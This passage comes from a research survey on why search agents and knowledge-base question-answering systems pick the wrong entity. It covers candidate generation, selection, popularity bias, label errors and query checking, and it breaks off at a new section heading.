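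Search agents can also find the right document but miss the right page within it. In *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?*, 35.7% of 3,273 wrong answers about PDF collections came from agents that never retrieved the right document. The paper counts runs that found the right document but not the right page separately. Counting retrieval failures by page would include both groups.

Pagadala and colleagues tested these steps one at a time on BrowseComp-Plus, with Qwen3.5-35B and Nvidia's Nemotron as the agents. First they raised the number of results per search from five to 20 while the wrong hint was in place. The agents found 8.6 percentage points more of the gold documents but opened them no more often, and accuracy changed by only 0.5 points (95% confidence interval −5.0 to 6.0).

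When the researchers next placed a gold page at the top of the first search results, the agents still opened a page with the decisive text in only 36% to 46% of runs. Putting the decisive passage directly into the prompt raised accuracy over ordinary search by 57.1 points for Qwen3.5 and 26.0 points for Nemotron. These last two tests used only about 25 questions, so the exact gains are uncertain.

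Nemotron gained less partly because it didn't stop searching. In 19 of 51 runs it used all 20 rounds and then returned no answer, although the passage had been in its prompt from the start. It was right in 21 of the 26 cases where it answered in the required format. The large gains support the view that agents fail mainly for lack of evidence. They also mean that a count of retrieved documents overstates how much evidence an agent has read.

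### Restarting failed runs

Liang and colleagues also tested whether a diagnosis could help an agent recover. In their system, GPT-5.5 examines a failed run in three ways: as a whole, backwards from the conditions the answer should meet, and forwards from the first step. It then compares the three diagnoses with the record, picks the earliest decisive mistake and writes instructions for continuing from there. It is told that the run failed but isn't given the correct answer.

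The test used LiveBrowseComp, a set of 335 questions about recently published facts. Without tools, agents answer fewer than 2% of them correctly. With search, Kimi K2.6 answered 114 correctly, and 213 of its failed runs ended in a gradable answer. The researchers either restarted these 213 runs from scratch or resumed them at the diagnosed mistake, keeping everything before it. They did the same with Quest-35B, a smaller model specialised for research.

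| Method | Kimi K2.6 runs repaired, of 213 | Kimi K2.6 accuracy | Quest-35B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original run | | 34.0% | 9.0% |
| New attempt from the start | 20 | 40.0% | 13.4% |
| Resumed with general advice to reconsider | 12 | 37.6% | 13.1% |
| Resumed with instructions from a single-prompt diagnosis | 9 | 36.7% | 12.2% |
| Resumed with instructions from the full system | 37 | 45.1% | 18.2% |

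For Kimi K2.6, general advice repaired fewer runs than a new attempt, even though the agent resumed at the point where the full system had located the mistake. Liang and colleagues suggest that the text left in place keeps the agent following its flawed reasoning, which a new attempt avoids. GPT-5.5 also wrote the single-prompt instructions, which repaired only nine runs, so having a stronger model give advice doesn't by itself explain the full system's benefit.

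The full system beats a plain retry by 17 questions, but that advantage depends on knowing which runs failed. The researchers had the correct answers and restarted only the wrong runs. A developer without an answer key would have to restart some correct runs too, and might replace right answers with wrong ones.

Many repairs are searches for something else, regardless of how the mistake is labeled. The run that ended with the South Sudanese economist was labeled as relying on an unverified source, but the annotator advised ignoring the crossword fragment and searching news sites for the distinctive details in the question.

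## Tests of choosing the right entity from a candidate list

Search agents often choose the wrong person or organisation, but they seldom keep a list of the candidates they considered. Entity linking is easier to study because the list is explicit, so researchers can check whether the correct entry was on it and, if so, whether the system chose it.

### How systems make the list

Candidate lists usually start from an alias table, which gives the prior probability that a name refers to each entry. These probabilities come from counting how often Wikipedia editors link a name, such as "England", to each page, without regard to the surrounding text. *Improving Entity Disambiguation by Reasoning over a Knowledge Base* (Ayoola, Fisher and Pierleoni, 2022) took the 30 entries with the highest priors for each name. *Knowledge Graphs for Enhancing Large Language Models in Entity Disambiguation* (Pons,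 Bilalli and Queralt, 2025) used lists of ten, adding results from an embedding search when the link counts supplied too few.

For names that the table lacks, a system can search the entries' titles and descriptions with BM25 or embeddings. *LELA* (Haffoudhi, Suchanek and Holzenberger, 2026) compared the two methods on matching phrases about job skills to ESCO, a standard list of skills. Embeddings reached 95.6% candidate recall with 64 candidates, while BM25 reached 80.8% with 200.

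Language models can also generate candidates. In *Beyond Single-Negative Preference*, Nguyen, Boros and colleagues (2026) worked with digitised historical newspapers, where scanning errors and old spellings often make a simple lookup fail. In their system, a language model generates names that the passage might refer to. The system keeps the names that match a real entry and adds candidates from an alias table.

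### How systems choose from it

The fastest method compares an embedding of the name in its sentence with an embedding of each candidate's description. A second method uses a reranker, which scores one candidate at a time. Haffoudhi and colleagues use a language model that judges whether the candidate $e$ fits the text $T$, and compute

$$\text{score}(T,e)=\sigma(\ell_{\text{yes}}-\ell_{\text{no}})$$

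Here $\ell_{\text{yes}}$ and $\ell_{\text{no}}$ are the model's raw scores for the answers "yes" and "no", and $\sigma$ converts their difference to a number between 0 and 1.

In the third method, a language model receives a numbered list of all the candidates with short descriptions and outputs the number of the one it selects. This lets the model compare the candidates directly.

Suppose the question is "Where did Michael Jordan earn his doctorate?" and the list has three entries, with these invented scores:

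| Candidate | Prior | $\ell_{\text{yes}}-\ell_{\text{no}}$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Basketball player | 0.95 | 2.0 | 0.88 |
| 2. Computer scientist | 0.03 | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| 3. Actor (Michael B. Jordan) | 0.02 | −1.0 | 0.27 |

The basketball player's description mentions a university, so he seems to fit the question fairly well. The scientist also fits but scores second, so a system that takes the highest score links the name to the wrong man. A model that sees the whole list may answer "2", the scientist, because only his description mentions a PhD. Either way, the name is a success under candidate recall, because the scientist was on the list.

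Comparing candidates helps most when the reranker has no training for the task. Haffoudhi and colleagues tested this on ZESHEL, a set of names from fan wikis about subjects such as Lego and *Star Trek*. An off-the-shelf reranker's first choice was right for 27.2% of the names whose correct entry was on the candidate list. A language model that reasoned about the reranker's top ten before choosing was right for 83.1% of them.

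In these tests, a list of about ten candidates best balanced candidate recall and selection accuracy, and longer lists hurt small models most. With all 64 candidates instead of ten, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 fell from 68.0% to 62.1%, while the larger Magistral Small stayed at 83.1%. But shortening the list can remove the correct entry. The reranker kept 98% of the correct entries that the search had found on one fan wiki, but only 63% on scientific acronyms.

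### How much each step loses

Nguyen and colleagues measured both steps on seven historical newspaper datasets from two collections, HIPE and NewsEye. They also ran an oracle experiment that replaced the system's choice with the correct entry whenever that entry was on the candidate list.

| Newspapers | Candidate recall | Selection accuracy | Entry not on list | Wrong choice from list | Gain from perfect selection |
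|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIPE, French | 87.2% | 67.9% | 12.8% | 28.0% | 21.6 points |
| HIPE, German | 83.4% | 64.9% | 16.6% | 29.3% | 23.3 |
| HIPE, English | 82.6% | 84.1% | 17.4% | 13.1% | 7.7 |
| NewsEye, French | 88.5% | 67.1% | 11.5% | 29.1% | 16.2 |
| NewsEye, German | 84.7% | 56.8% | 15.3% | 36.6% | 19.4 |
| NewsEye, Finnish | 88.2% | 53.0% | 11.8% | 41.5% | 22.0 |
| NewsEye, Swedish | 84.2% | 69.8% | 15.8% | 25.4% | 16.5 |

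The two middle columns can be calculated from the first two and show how many of the names that have an entry were lost at each step. The gains in the last column are smaller than the share of wrong choices because they are averaged over all names, including those with no entry.

In six of the seven sets, the model got 1.6 to 3.5 times as many names wrong by choosing the wrong candidate as it did because the right entity was missing from the list. The paper's abstract calls candidate retrieval "a key bottleneck", but its conclusion describes ranking as the primary challenge, which fits these figures better. The exception is English, where perfect lists would fix about 15% of the names that have an entry, if the model chose as well from the improved lists, and perfect selection would fix about 13%.

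Systems also lose accuracy on names that have no entry. Nguyen and colleagues report that their system often proposes a plausible entry for such a name instead of none. In the job-skills test, about 45% of the phrases have no counterpart in ESCO, so a program that always answers "none" scores 44.6%. That is higher than the 39.4% scored by the best real system that Haffoudhi and colleagues list.

Ayoola and colleagues built a model that scores candidates by their descriptions, their types and the facts that connect them to other names in the document. For example, if a text about someone called Clinton suggests that the person was born in Hope, Arkansas, the recorded fact that Bill Clinton was born there raises his score. The researchers examined 50 of the model's errors on ShadowLink, a test of names whose intended meaning is often not the most popular one. In 32 of them, the correct entry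 wasn't among the 30 candidates, whereas such omissions accounted for a minority of the errors in the newspaper study.

The full results agree with that sample. The list lacked the correct entry for about 25% of these names, and the model got about 39% of all the names wrong, so missing candidates explain nearly two thirds of the errors. When the correct entry was on the list, the model chose it roughly 81% of the time, a higher rate than in six of the seven newspaper sets. A longer list would have helped little, since using every entry in the alias table instead of the top 30 raised candidate recall only from 75.3% to 76.8%.

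### Lists with the right entry and too many similar ones

In *Select, Don't Train*, Polat, Daza and colleagues (2026) varied the source of the candidates but kept the method of choosing the same. They used Wikipedia's search, a BM25 search of a curated dictionary of entries, and VERBALIZED, an embedding retriever trained for entity linking. Each supplied 16 candidates, and a language model picked one by number or answered "None of the candidates". They tested the combinations on ZELDA, a collection of nine sets of news, web and social media text. The scores are F1, which equals the share of names linked correctly if a system links every name.

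| Source of candidates | Correct entry ranked first | Correct entry in top 16 | F1 with GPT-5.4-mini choosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia search | 69.9% | 93.3% | 82.2 |
| BM25 | 65.7% | 90.4% | 86.3 |
| VERBALIZED | 82.0% | 95.1% | 88.5 |

VERBALIZED scored 82.3 when its first result was taken as the answer, so having GPT-5.4-mini choose added about six points. BM25, which needed no training, beat VERBALIZED's first results by four points.

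Wikipedia search apparently found more correct entries than BM25 but led to worse links. Polat and colleagues suggest that its candidate lists were noisier because they included broad entries and disambiguation pages. However, another table in the paper gives the share of names with no correct candidate as 12.1% for Wikipedia search, not the 6.7% implied here. If 12.1% is right, Wikipedia search found fewer correct entries than BM25, which could explain much of the gap in link quality without noise.

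The results on Reddit posts are better evidence that a list can be too noisy. VERBALIZED had the correct entry in its top 16 for 98.2% of those names and BM25 for 97.2%, but GPT-5.4-mini had an F1 of 90.8 with the VERBALIZED lists and 94.3 with the BM25 lists. The three other models that Polat and colleagues tested without extra training also did worse with the VERBALIZED lists. Nguyen and colleagues saw something similar in French newspapers when the same model chose from candidates suggested by two different language models. One model's suggestions had a recall of 72.2% and led to an F1 of 62.0, while the other's had a recall of 68.8% and led to an F1 of 71.5. They measured recall before adding candidates from the alias table, so the final lists may have differed less.

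A model is more likely to choose the wrong entity when the list includes entries similar to the correct one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each unrelated entry has a 0.5% chance of drawing the model away from the correct one, independently of the others, and each similar entry has a 5% chance. With 15 unrelated entries, the model chooses correctly 93% of the time. If five of the 15 are similar instead, that drops to 74%.

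Polat and colleagues read 30 cases in which the three sources had led to different results. For one mention of "Asian Cup", the VERBALIZED list included the correct entity, the 1996 tournament, along with the competition in general and several regional variants. GPT-5.4-mini chose the page for the competition in general. For "Japan", the list included both the national football team and the under-23 team. BM25 gave more focused lists for such names.

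In the "England" cases, however, a cleaner list didn't help. Both BM25 and Wikipedia search included the England football team among the candidates, and the text clearly described a match, but the model repeatedly chose the country. Polat and colleagues attribute this to the country's greater prominence. They also conclude from the 30 cases that the quality of the candidates matters more than recall. That conclusion is too strong, since they picked cases where the sources disagreed, and the source with the highest recall also had the best average score.

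The option to answer "None of the candidates" helped only partly. BM25 left the correct entry off the list for 9.6% of names, and GPT-5.4-mini chose this option in 45% of those cases. When it rejected the whole list, it was right three times out of four.

### When reasoning before choosing helps

Writing out reasoning takes much more computation than giving a number. In *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?*, Haffoudhi, Suchanek and Holzenberger (2026) tested when it helps enough to justify the extra computation. They trained small models on names from Wikipedia. Some models scored each candidate separately, some picked from a list of ten immediately, and some reasoned before picking. Each reasoning model answered ten times, and its most common choice counted as its answer. The table shows the percentage correct for the largest models, which have about 4 billion parameters.

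| Method | ZELDA (familiar material) | Fan wikis, no further training | Fan wikis, 100 labelled names from each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score each candidate | 81.0 | 77.6 | 83.8 |
| Pick from the list | 79.5 | 77.3 | 81.8 |
| Reason, then pick (best version) | 80.5 | 83.7 | 85.9 |

On familiar material, reasoning corrected 2.9% of the links and introduced errors in 3.0%, so the extra computation did not improve accuracy overall. On the fan wikis, without further training, it corrected 9.2% and introduced errors in 3.2%.

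Part of the difference comes from the reranker's uncertainty, measured by the gap between its top two raw scores (0.5 in the Jordan example). The methods disagree mostly when this gap is small, and small gaps are more common on unfamiliar material. But even after the researchers adjusted for the gap, reasoning on the fan wikis corrected about twice as many links as it broke. The gap is therefore a poor guide to which method to trust, and using it to decide when to reason added at most 1.1 points over the better single method.

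Reasoning helped most on names that match several titles except for a distinguishing phrase, as in "Michael Jordan (footballer)", where it beat scoring each candidate by 8.7 points. Reasoning matters far more for models with no training in entity linking. In the *LELA* tests, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 76.8% on the fan wikis with reasoning and 54.2% without it.

BM25 left the correct entry off the candidate list for 32% of the fan-wiki names, and the scores exclude those names. If they were included, the best 4-billion-parameter model without further training would link only about 57% of names correctly. Reasoning would raise accuracy by about four points over scoring, much less than the missing candidates would lower it.

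### Popularity bias

A system that combines the prior with the text is in effect using Bayes' rule:

$$P(e\mid\text{name},\text{text})\;\propto\;P(e\mid\text{name})\times P(\text{text}\mid e,\text{name})$$

In an example from Ayoola and colleagues, "England" refers to the country with probability 0.92 and to the football team with probability 0.08. The system therefore chooses the team only if the text is more than 11.5 times as likely for the team as for the country. If it is only ten times as likely, multiplying each prior by the relative likelihood of the text gives 0.92 for the country and 0.80 for the team, so the system chooses the country. An accurate prior improves results on average. Popularity bias is the error of giving the prior too much weight or the context too little.

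Most tests hardly penalise systems for defaulting to a name's most popular meaning, because that meaning is usually correct in ordinary text. Always choosing the most frequent entry gets an average of 64.7% of names right across the nine ZELDA sets, and 83.4% on Reddit posts.

Provatorova, Vakulenko and colleagues built ShadowLink to measure the bias (*Robustness Evaluation of Entity Disambiguation Using Prior Probes*, 2021). They say that one entity "overshadows" another if they share a name and the first is more common, as Michael Jordan the basketball player overshadows the scientist. They took short passages from web pages cited in Wikipedia and replaced each full name with an ambiguous one, so "John Smith" might become "Smith". The correct entity is the more popular one in the Top part of the test and a less popular one in the Shadow part. A third part, Tail, has rare entities whose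 names are mostly unambiguous.

The best of eight systems had an F1 of only 0.35 on Shadow. Every system had its highest precision on Tail, so rarity alone doesn't explain the low scores. Two people averaged 0.96 on Shadow and 0.95 on Top, but their task was easier. They chose between two entries, while the systems could name any entity, and the researchers first removed 14 of the 91 passages because at least one person found them ambiguous.

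Provatorova and colleagues put the same names into sentences that gave no clue to the entity, such as "This reminded me of Smith today," to find each system's default choices. Most of the correct answers on Top matched these defaults, as did most of the errors on Shadow, so the systems had often made no use of the context.

Shadow scores can also be low because the less popular entity is often missing from the candidate list. *Focusing on Context is NICE* (2022) kept only the names for which its candidate generator had found the correct entry, which left 491 of the original 904 Shadow names and 614 of the 904 Top names. The standard ZELDA lists contain the correct entry for 56.7% of Shadow names.

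With better lists and a newer model, most of the difference in score between Shadow and Top disappears, but the model still chooses less accurately on Shadow. GPT-5.4-mini scored 83.8 on Shadow and 84.8 on Top when it chose from VERBALIZED's candidates. The correct entry was on the list for 95.4% of Shadow names and 89.6% of Top names, so the model reached about 88% of the maximum possible score on Shadow and about 95% on Top.

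Models can also rely too much on context. In a sentence about a basketball team starting a series of games "in Phoenix", GPT-3.5 linked the city's name to the Phoenix Suns. Pons and colleagues found this to be one of the most common mistakes when the model had a list of names without descriptions.

### Whether the order of the list matters

*It Depends* (2025) tested models on conversations that mention three entities and then refer to them ambiguously. It averaged the results over different orders of the entities, so a model with no preference for position would choose each position a third of the time. GPT-4o chose the first entity 34.5% of the time, the second 24.5% and the third 41.0%. GPT-4o-mini chose the middle entity less often, 18.7% of the time.

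Long lists seem to produce a different pattern. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) found that models favoured early options more as lists grew, although the correct answers were spread evenly. The effect was particularly strong in smaller models. Reversing the numbering indicated that the models responded mainly to an option's place in the text rather than its number.

The order of the candidates may hardly matter when the list is short and the choice is easy. *Maya a1* (2026) rotated the options in three classification tasks, each with three or five options, and Google's Gemma 4 31B changed its answer on 0% to 2.4% of the items. These options were category labels rather than entities, and the model was right at least 96.6% of the time, which means that few items were hard for it.

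The *LELA* tests shuffled real entity candidates. Haffoudhi and colleagues found that larger models were fairly robust to the order and smaller ones more sensitive, and they recommend sorting the list by the reranker's score. This probably helps on average, because a model that favours early positions will then favour likely candidates. But when the reranker is wrong, as in the Michael Jordan example, sorting would make its mistake harder to correct.

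### Near misses and faulty labels

Some wrong links are close to the right entry. Hou, Zhang and Meng (2025), in *Harnessing Deep LLM Participation for Robust Entity Linking*, report three about equally common kinds of error in their system, DeepEL. The link can be too broad, such as Russia instead of Moscow, or too narrow, such as Sony Music instead of Sony. In other cases the system gives no answer although the correct entry is on the list, as happened with Washington, D.C.

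DeepEL has a language model describe each name before it looks for candidates, and Hou and colleagues trace many of these errors to that description. For "Sony", the model wrote about the company's artistic achievements and the musicians it had signed, which made Sony Music look like the better match. Even so, removing the descriptions lowered average F1 on ten test sets from 0.825 to 0.799.

Hou and colleagues also list a fourth category, in which they believe the test's own label is wrong. One example comes from KORE, a set of short, deliberately ambiguous sentences. The label for "Stefani" is Lady Gaga, but they consider Gwen Stefani clearly better. The label is defensible, though, because the sentence, which Pons and colleagues quote, is about "Justin, Stefani and Kate". These all appear to be first names, and Lady Gaga's first name is Stefani.

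Other labels are plainly wrong. Pons and colleagues found "English", in a sentence about communication skills, labelled as England. Another sentence says that "Onassis married Kennedy" in 1968, but the label for Onassis is Jacqueline Kennedy Onassis instead of Aristotle Onassis. Of 21 errors their system made on two small test sets, the researchers attributed 12 to the language model (GPT-3.5), five to ambiguous cases, three to faulty data in the knowledge base and one to a wrong label. GPT-4 resolved eight of those 12 cases correctly.

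Faulty or ambiguous labels were much more common among the errors that Ayoola and colleagues checked on AIDA, a widely used set of Reuters news articles. They accounted for 24 of 50 errors, while another 18 occurred because the correct entry was missing from the list. Many of the label problems involved national sports teams. In "Australia's fixture", for instance, "Australia" could mean the country or its rugby team. Polat and colleagues took their "England" cases from the same test set, so some of those errors may also depend on how the annotators chose to label teams. The model that Ayoola and colleagues tested had an F1 of 90.4 on AIDA. If about half of its apparent errors came from doubtful labels, those labels lowered its score by four or five points, so a difference of a point or two between good systems on this test means little.

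## Wrong entities in question answering over knowledge bases

Entity-linking tests count wrong links, but a user sees only the answer. To answer from a knowledge base, a system has to turn the question into a query the database can run. It links the names in the question to entries, picks the relations needed to answer it, and combines them in a formal language such as SPARQL.

Freebase, for example, keeps a record for each stage of a person's education, and the record points to an institution and a degree. With readable names in place of the database's codes, the question "Where did Michael Jordan earn his doctorate?" becomes:

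```
SELECT ?university WHERE {
  Michael_I_Jordan   education     ?record .
  ?record            institution   ?university .
  ?record            degree        PhD .
}
```

The words with question marks are unknowns. The database searches for values that make all three lines true and returns the University of California, San Diego.

Suppose the linker puts the basketball player in the first line. None of his education records includes a PhD, so the query returns nothing, which at least suggests that something went wrong. But the system might write a simpler query without the third line, which would return the University of North Carolina. That answer is true of the basketball player, and it is a university, as the question requires, so checking the answer's type wouldn't catch the mistake.

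Reading the query may not help either, because real queries identify entries by codes. In Freebase, the book *Gulliver's Travels* is 0btc7 and a television miniseries with the same name is 090s_0.

### How many errors involve linking

Estimates of the share of errors due to entity linking range from 9% to 56%. One of the best-known comes from *Beyond I.I.D.* (Gu, Sadler and colleagues, 2021), which introduced GrailQA, a set of 64,331 questions over Freebase. Many of the questions use a name that people use on the web, such as "FDA", instead of the entity's formal name. The paper's best baseline lists the possible queries within two relations of each linked entity, then uses a neural network to pick the one that best fits the question.

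In a sample of 100 baseline errors, 34 questions had no suitable query on the list, 33 had a linking error and 26 had a wrong relation. In a question about songs added to "RB", the video game *Rock Band*, the linker didn't detect "RB" as a name. In "What is the belief of Mo?", it linked "Mo" to the state of Missouri, the most popular match, instead of the Mo religion.

Faldu, Bhattacharya and Mausam (2024), in *RetinaQA*, tested a newer system on a version of GrailQA with some facts and relations deleted, so some questions had no answer. The system made 1,691 errors on the 6,808 questions that still had an answer, and 949 of these (56%) involved a linking error. But the same error could also involve a missing relation or entity type (460 cases) or a wrong outline for the query (420 cases).

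At least one of these three problems occurred in 1,183 errors. Between 460 and 880 of them had a problem other than linking, depending on how much the other two categories overlap. The remaining 303 to 723, or 18% to 43% of all errors, involved linking but neither of the other two problems. The GrailQA baseline's 33% falls within that range, so the counting rule alone could explain why the RetinaQA figure is higher.

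*Modeling Global Semantics for Question Answering over Knowledge Bases* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2021) attributed only nine of 100 errors to linking. The system couldn't build a suitable query for 42 of the questions, and another 33 failed because of faults in the question sets or the knowledge base. Some of those faults arose because the researchers used Wikidata for questions written for Freebase. The names were probably easier to link, since Gu and colleagues note that simple string matching finds names well enough in WebQuestions, the source of one of these sets.

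| | Gu and colleagues | Faldu and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | GrailQA | GrailQA with some facts deleted | Mainly older sets, adapted to Wikidata |
| Linker | Takes the most popular match | Ranks candidates by their relations | S-MART, first developed for tweets |
| Errors examined | 100 | 1,691 | 100 |
| Causes per error | One | One or more | One |
| Linking's share of errors | 33% | 56% | 9% |
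| Linking errors as a share of all questions | About 16% | 14% | Less than 9% |

The last row varies much less than the row above it because linking's share of the errors depends heavily on how often the rest of the system fails. For example, 77% of RetinaQA's errors involved linking on questions similar to its training data, compared with 52% on questions with relations or entity types absent from that data. Yet linking errors affected a smaller share of the familiar questions (10%) than of the unfamiliar ones (19%).

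### Supplying the correct entity

Some researchers have given systems the correct entities and measured how much the answers improve. *RNG-KBQA* (Ye, Yavuz and colleagues, 2021) reports such a comparison for an earlier system, ReTraCk, on WebQSP, a set of real search queries. ReTraCk's F1, which here compares the set of answers returned with the correct set, was 71.0 with its own linker and 74.7 with the correct entities. Perfect linking therefore closed about 13% of the gap between the system's original score and a perfect score of 100.

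The gain was even smaller on MetaQA, a set of questions about films. According to *Query-Side Attacks on GNN-Based KGQA* (2026), the correct entities raised accuracy from 79.3% to 80.5% on two-relation questions and from 27.7% to 30.7% on three-relation questions. When the system also received the part of the knowledge base that the dataset supplies for each question, accuracy on three-relation questions was 95.9%. Most of the lost accuracy on those questions therefore came from collecting the wrong facts around the entity rather than from choosing the wrong entity.

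Alekseev, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025) tested two entity linkers with the same query-writing model in *The benefits of query-based KGQA systems for complex and temporal questions*. On PAT, a set of questions whose answers change over time, one linker had an F1 of 93.1 and the other at most 45.0. The better linker raised answer F1 only from 28.1 to 39.0, because the system still had to find the right relations and write a correct query.

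These gains are smaller than might be expected from the RetinaQA error count. A correct entity helps only if every later step also works, and the names in some of these sets are easier to link than those in GrailQA. Gold entities might therefore help more on GrailQA. There, a better but still imperfect linker raised the F1 of Ye and colleagues' system by seven points.

### Questions that fit several entities

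Even a perfect linker sometimes can't identify the expected entity, because the question fits more than one. Annotators wrote each of the 108,442 questions in SimpleQuestions after seeing the one Freebase fact that should answer it, probably without knowing about other entries with the same name. One annotator wrote "who wrote gulliver's travels?" about the television miniseries. A system that chooses the book gets no credit, even if it returns Jonathan Swift, because the benchmark checks the entity and relation instead of the answer.

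Petrochuk and Zettlemoyer (2018), in *SimpleQuestions Nearly Solved*, searched automatically for ambiguous questions. For each question, they found all the entries that share the name it mentions and all the relations that the same wording expresses elsewhere in the dataset. They counted the question as ambiguous if Freebase had facts for more than one of the resulting entity-relation pairs. This was true of 33.9% of the 10,845 questions they examined.

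A system can still guess the most common reading of an ambiguous question. Petrochuk and Zettlemoyer calculated that the best guesses would be right on about 56% of the ambiguous questions, bringing overall accuracy to 85.2%. Another 1.8% of questions never mention the entity, such as "Which book is written about?", where the intended subject is California. These questions lower the ceiling to 83.4%. An earlier paper had reported 86.8%, but neither Petrochuk and Zettlemoyer nor another team could replicate it.

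Their own system scored 78.1%, or 91.5% when they accepted any valid reading of the question, so about 61% of its apparent errors were reasonable interpretations. They also read 50 of the remaining errors and found 14 more where the question fitted the system's answer as well as the expected one. The automatic search had missed such cases because it relied on exact wording, so the highest achievable score is probably below 83.4%.

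Newer benchmarks still have this problem. *DRBENCHER* (2026) generates questions that describe an entity through a set of clues. When annotators checked a sample, 28% of the faults they found were descriptions that didn't identify exactly one entity.

With a real user, the system could ask which entity they mean. *Conversational Task Disambiguation over Tabular Data* (2026) tested clarifying questions on ambiguous requests about tables, which involve other kinds of ambiguity too. On one dataset, the success rate was 26.3% without clarification, 66.7% when the system asked its own questions and 86.2% when it received every clarification it needed. The system often asked unnecessary questions and left out some necessary ones.

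### Using relations to choose the entity

Many early systems linked entities first and then looked for relations. This made the search for relations easier, but the linker couldn't use the relation as a clue to the entity.

*EARL* (Dubey, Banerjee and colleagues, 2018) chooses entities and relations together. In "Where was the founder of Tesla and SpaceX born?", "Tesla" could mean Nikola Tesla or the car company. EARL lists candidates for each of the phrases "founder", "Tesla", "SpaceX" and "born", then looks for a set of candidates, one from each list, that are close together in the knowledge base. The car company fits into such a set, but Nikola Tesla doesn't.

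One version of EARL chooses the candidates $v_1,\dots,v_n$, one for each phrase, that minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\text{cost}(v_i,v_{i+1})$$

The penalty is higher for candidates that are more steps apart. Finding the lowest total penalty is a form of the travelling salesman problem, which takes too long to solve exactly when there are many candidates. The other version trains a classifier to score each candidate by its position in the search results, its number of close connections to candidates on the other lists, and its total distance from them. The two methods were about equally accurate, but the classifier was much faster than an exact solution.

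EARL linked 65% of the entities correctly on LC-QuAD, a set of 5,000 mostly complex questions, compared with 56% for the best earlier tool. On QALD, a smaller set, it led by only one percentage point. It identified just 36% of the relations on LC-QuAD, so most of those questions would have failed even with perfect entity linking.

Missing candidates were another large source of error. Dubey and colleagues measured mean reciprocal rank, which averages one divided by the correct candidate's position and equals 1 if the correct candidate always comes first. With ten candidates per phrase, the score was 0.71. It rose to 0.91 when they added the correct candidate to the bottom of each list that lacked it.

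Choosing the wrong relation can also cause linking errors. *End-to-End Entity Linking and Disambiguation leveraging Word and Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (Nedelchev, Lehmann and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a user asking who produced *A Beautiful Mind*. The "produced by" relation indicates the film rather than the book. But Freebase also has a relation for executive producers, and a system that picks it by mistake could reject the right film if the entry lists no executive producer. Nedelchev and colleagues therefore compared relations by their embeddings, so that a nearly correct relation still supports choosing the film.

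Ye and colleagues used a simpler method that doesn't require choosing a relation first. Their linker takes the five most popular matches for a name and gives a neural network the question along with each candidate's relations. In the question "the music video stronger was directed by whom?", the most popular match for "stronger" is a song by Kanye West. The next is a music video by Britney Spears, and only that entry has a relation for a music video's director.

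This raised linking F1 on GrailQA from 72.2 to 79.6 and answer F1 from 67.4 to 74.4, recovering about a fifth of what the system had lost. RetinaQA later used the same linker, so its 949 linking errors remained after this improvement.

### Keeping several candidates until the query runs

A system can also delay choosing an entity. Dubey and colleagues describe STAGG, a 2015 system that kept the linker's ten best candidates, built possible queries from them and settled on an entity only when it chose a query. *BYOKG-RAG* (2025) similarly keeps three entries per name by default and explores the knowledge base from all of them.

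A system can also check a query by running it. Ye and colleagues' system writes several queries and uses the highest-ranked one that returns an answer. Faldu and colleagues found that adding this check to RetinaQA raised F1 from 80.6 to 83.3 on the original GrailQA, where every question has an answer. The gain doesn't measure the benefit of keeping several entities for each name, because RetinaQA's linker had already chosen one and the check corrects all kinds of faulty queries.

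In the Jordan example, the check would work if every query included the line about the PhD. The query about the basketball player would return nothing, and the system would move on to the scientist. Without that line, the system would accept North Carolina, because the check detects a wrong entity only when the query returns nothing.

This check can also introduce errors. If the knowledge base has no record of the scientist's doctorate, the correct query returns nothing, and the system tries other queries until one returns a result. Faldu and colleagues therefore turned the check off when some of the questions had no answer.

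### Language models that query the knowledge base as agents

In newer systems, an agent looks up names in the knowledge base, inspects an entry's relations, and runs and revises queries. This lets it recover from some wrong links. Linking still limits some of these systems, although few published results isolate its effect.

Language models usually have to look up an entry's code, because many codes can't be worked out from the name. *Text-to-SPARQL Goes Beyond English* (2025) gives its agent an entity-linking tool for this reason. Without a lookup, models may use codes they remember from training. When *SPARQL Query Generation with LLMs* (2025) asked models for queries over an imaginary knowledge base, some contained Wikidata codes instead of the ones in the prompt.

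Some current entity-linking methods are still simple. In *Reranking Answers of Large Language Models with Knowledge Graphs* (2026), GPT-5-mini writes the title of each entity in a question, and the system links each title to the first result from Wikidata's search. If the model writes "Michael Jordan" when the user means the scientist, the first result will probably be the basketball player, and the linker has no later step that checks this choice.

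Linking is particularly difficult in specialised knowledge bases. *DBLPLink 2.0* (2025) used language models to link names in 100 questions about computer science publications. The best model ranked the correct entry first only 50% of the time, and no model ranked it in the top ten more than 64% of the time. These models had at most 14 billion parameters, so a frontier model might choose better, but it would still need a search that finds the correct entry.

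Agents can do much better overall than fixed pipelines. *SPARQL-LLM* (2025) describes SPINACH, a language-model agent, as imitating how experts write queries. On QALD-10, a set of questions over Wikidata, Alekseev and colleagues list an F1 of 69.5 for SPINACH and 31.0 for their own best pipeline. The two systems also use different language models and different ways of choosing relations, so these scores don't show how much of the improvement comes from better linking.

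Training the agent on the task also helps. *KBQA-R1* (2025) trained a model with 8 billion parameters by reinforcement learning and reports an F1 of 83.4 on WebQSP. *GAPD* (2026) lists WebQSP scores of 73.3 for Kimi-K2.5 and 71.1 for GPT-5.3-Codex, which worked as agents without this training. Both scores are below the 75.6 that Ye and colleagues reached in 2021. Specialised training probably teaches a system the benchmark's conventions, such as which of two similar relations its annotators prefer. But on GrailQA questions with unfamiliar relations or entity types, Kimi-K2.5 had an F1 of 78.0, compared with 74.7 for the 2021 system.

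Other recent work does not test entity linking. *Search-on-Graph-R1* (2026) starts its agent from entities that are already linked, as earlier studies did. *Text-to-SPARQL Generation with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) supplies the correct entities and relations in the prompt and acknowledges that this removes a major source of errors. Both systems' scores therefore exclude the errors that a real linker would add.

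## Questions about entities that share a name or are little known

When a system has no entity linker, its retriever and reader determine which Michael Jordan the answer describes. They can fail when a name is so obscure that the retriever can't find it, or when several people share the name and most pages are about the famous one.

### Little-known names

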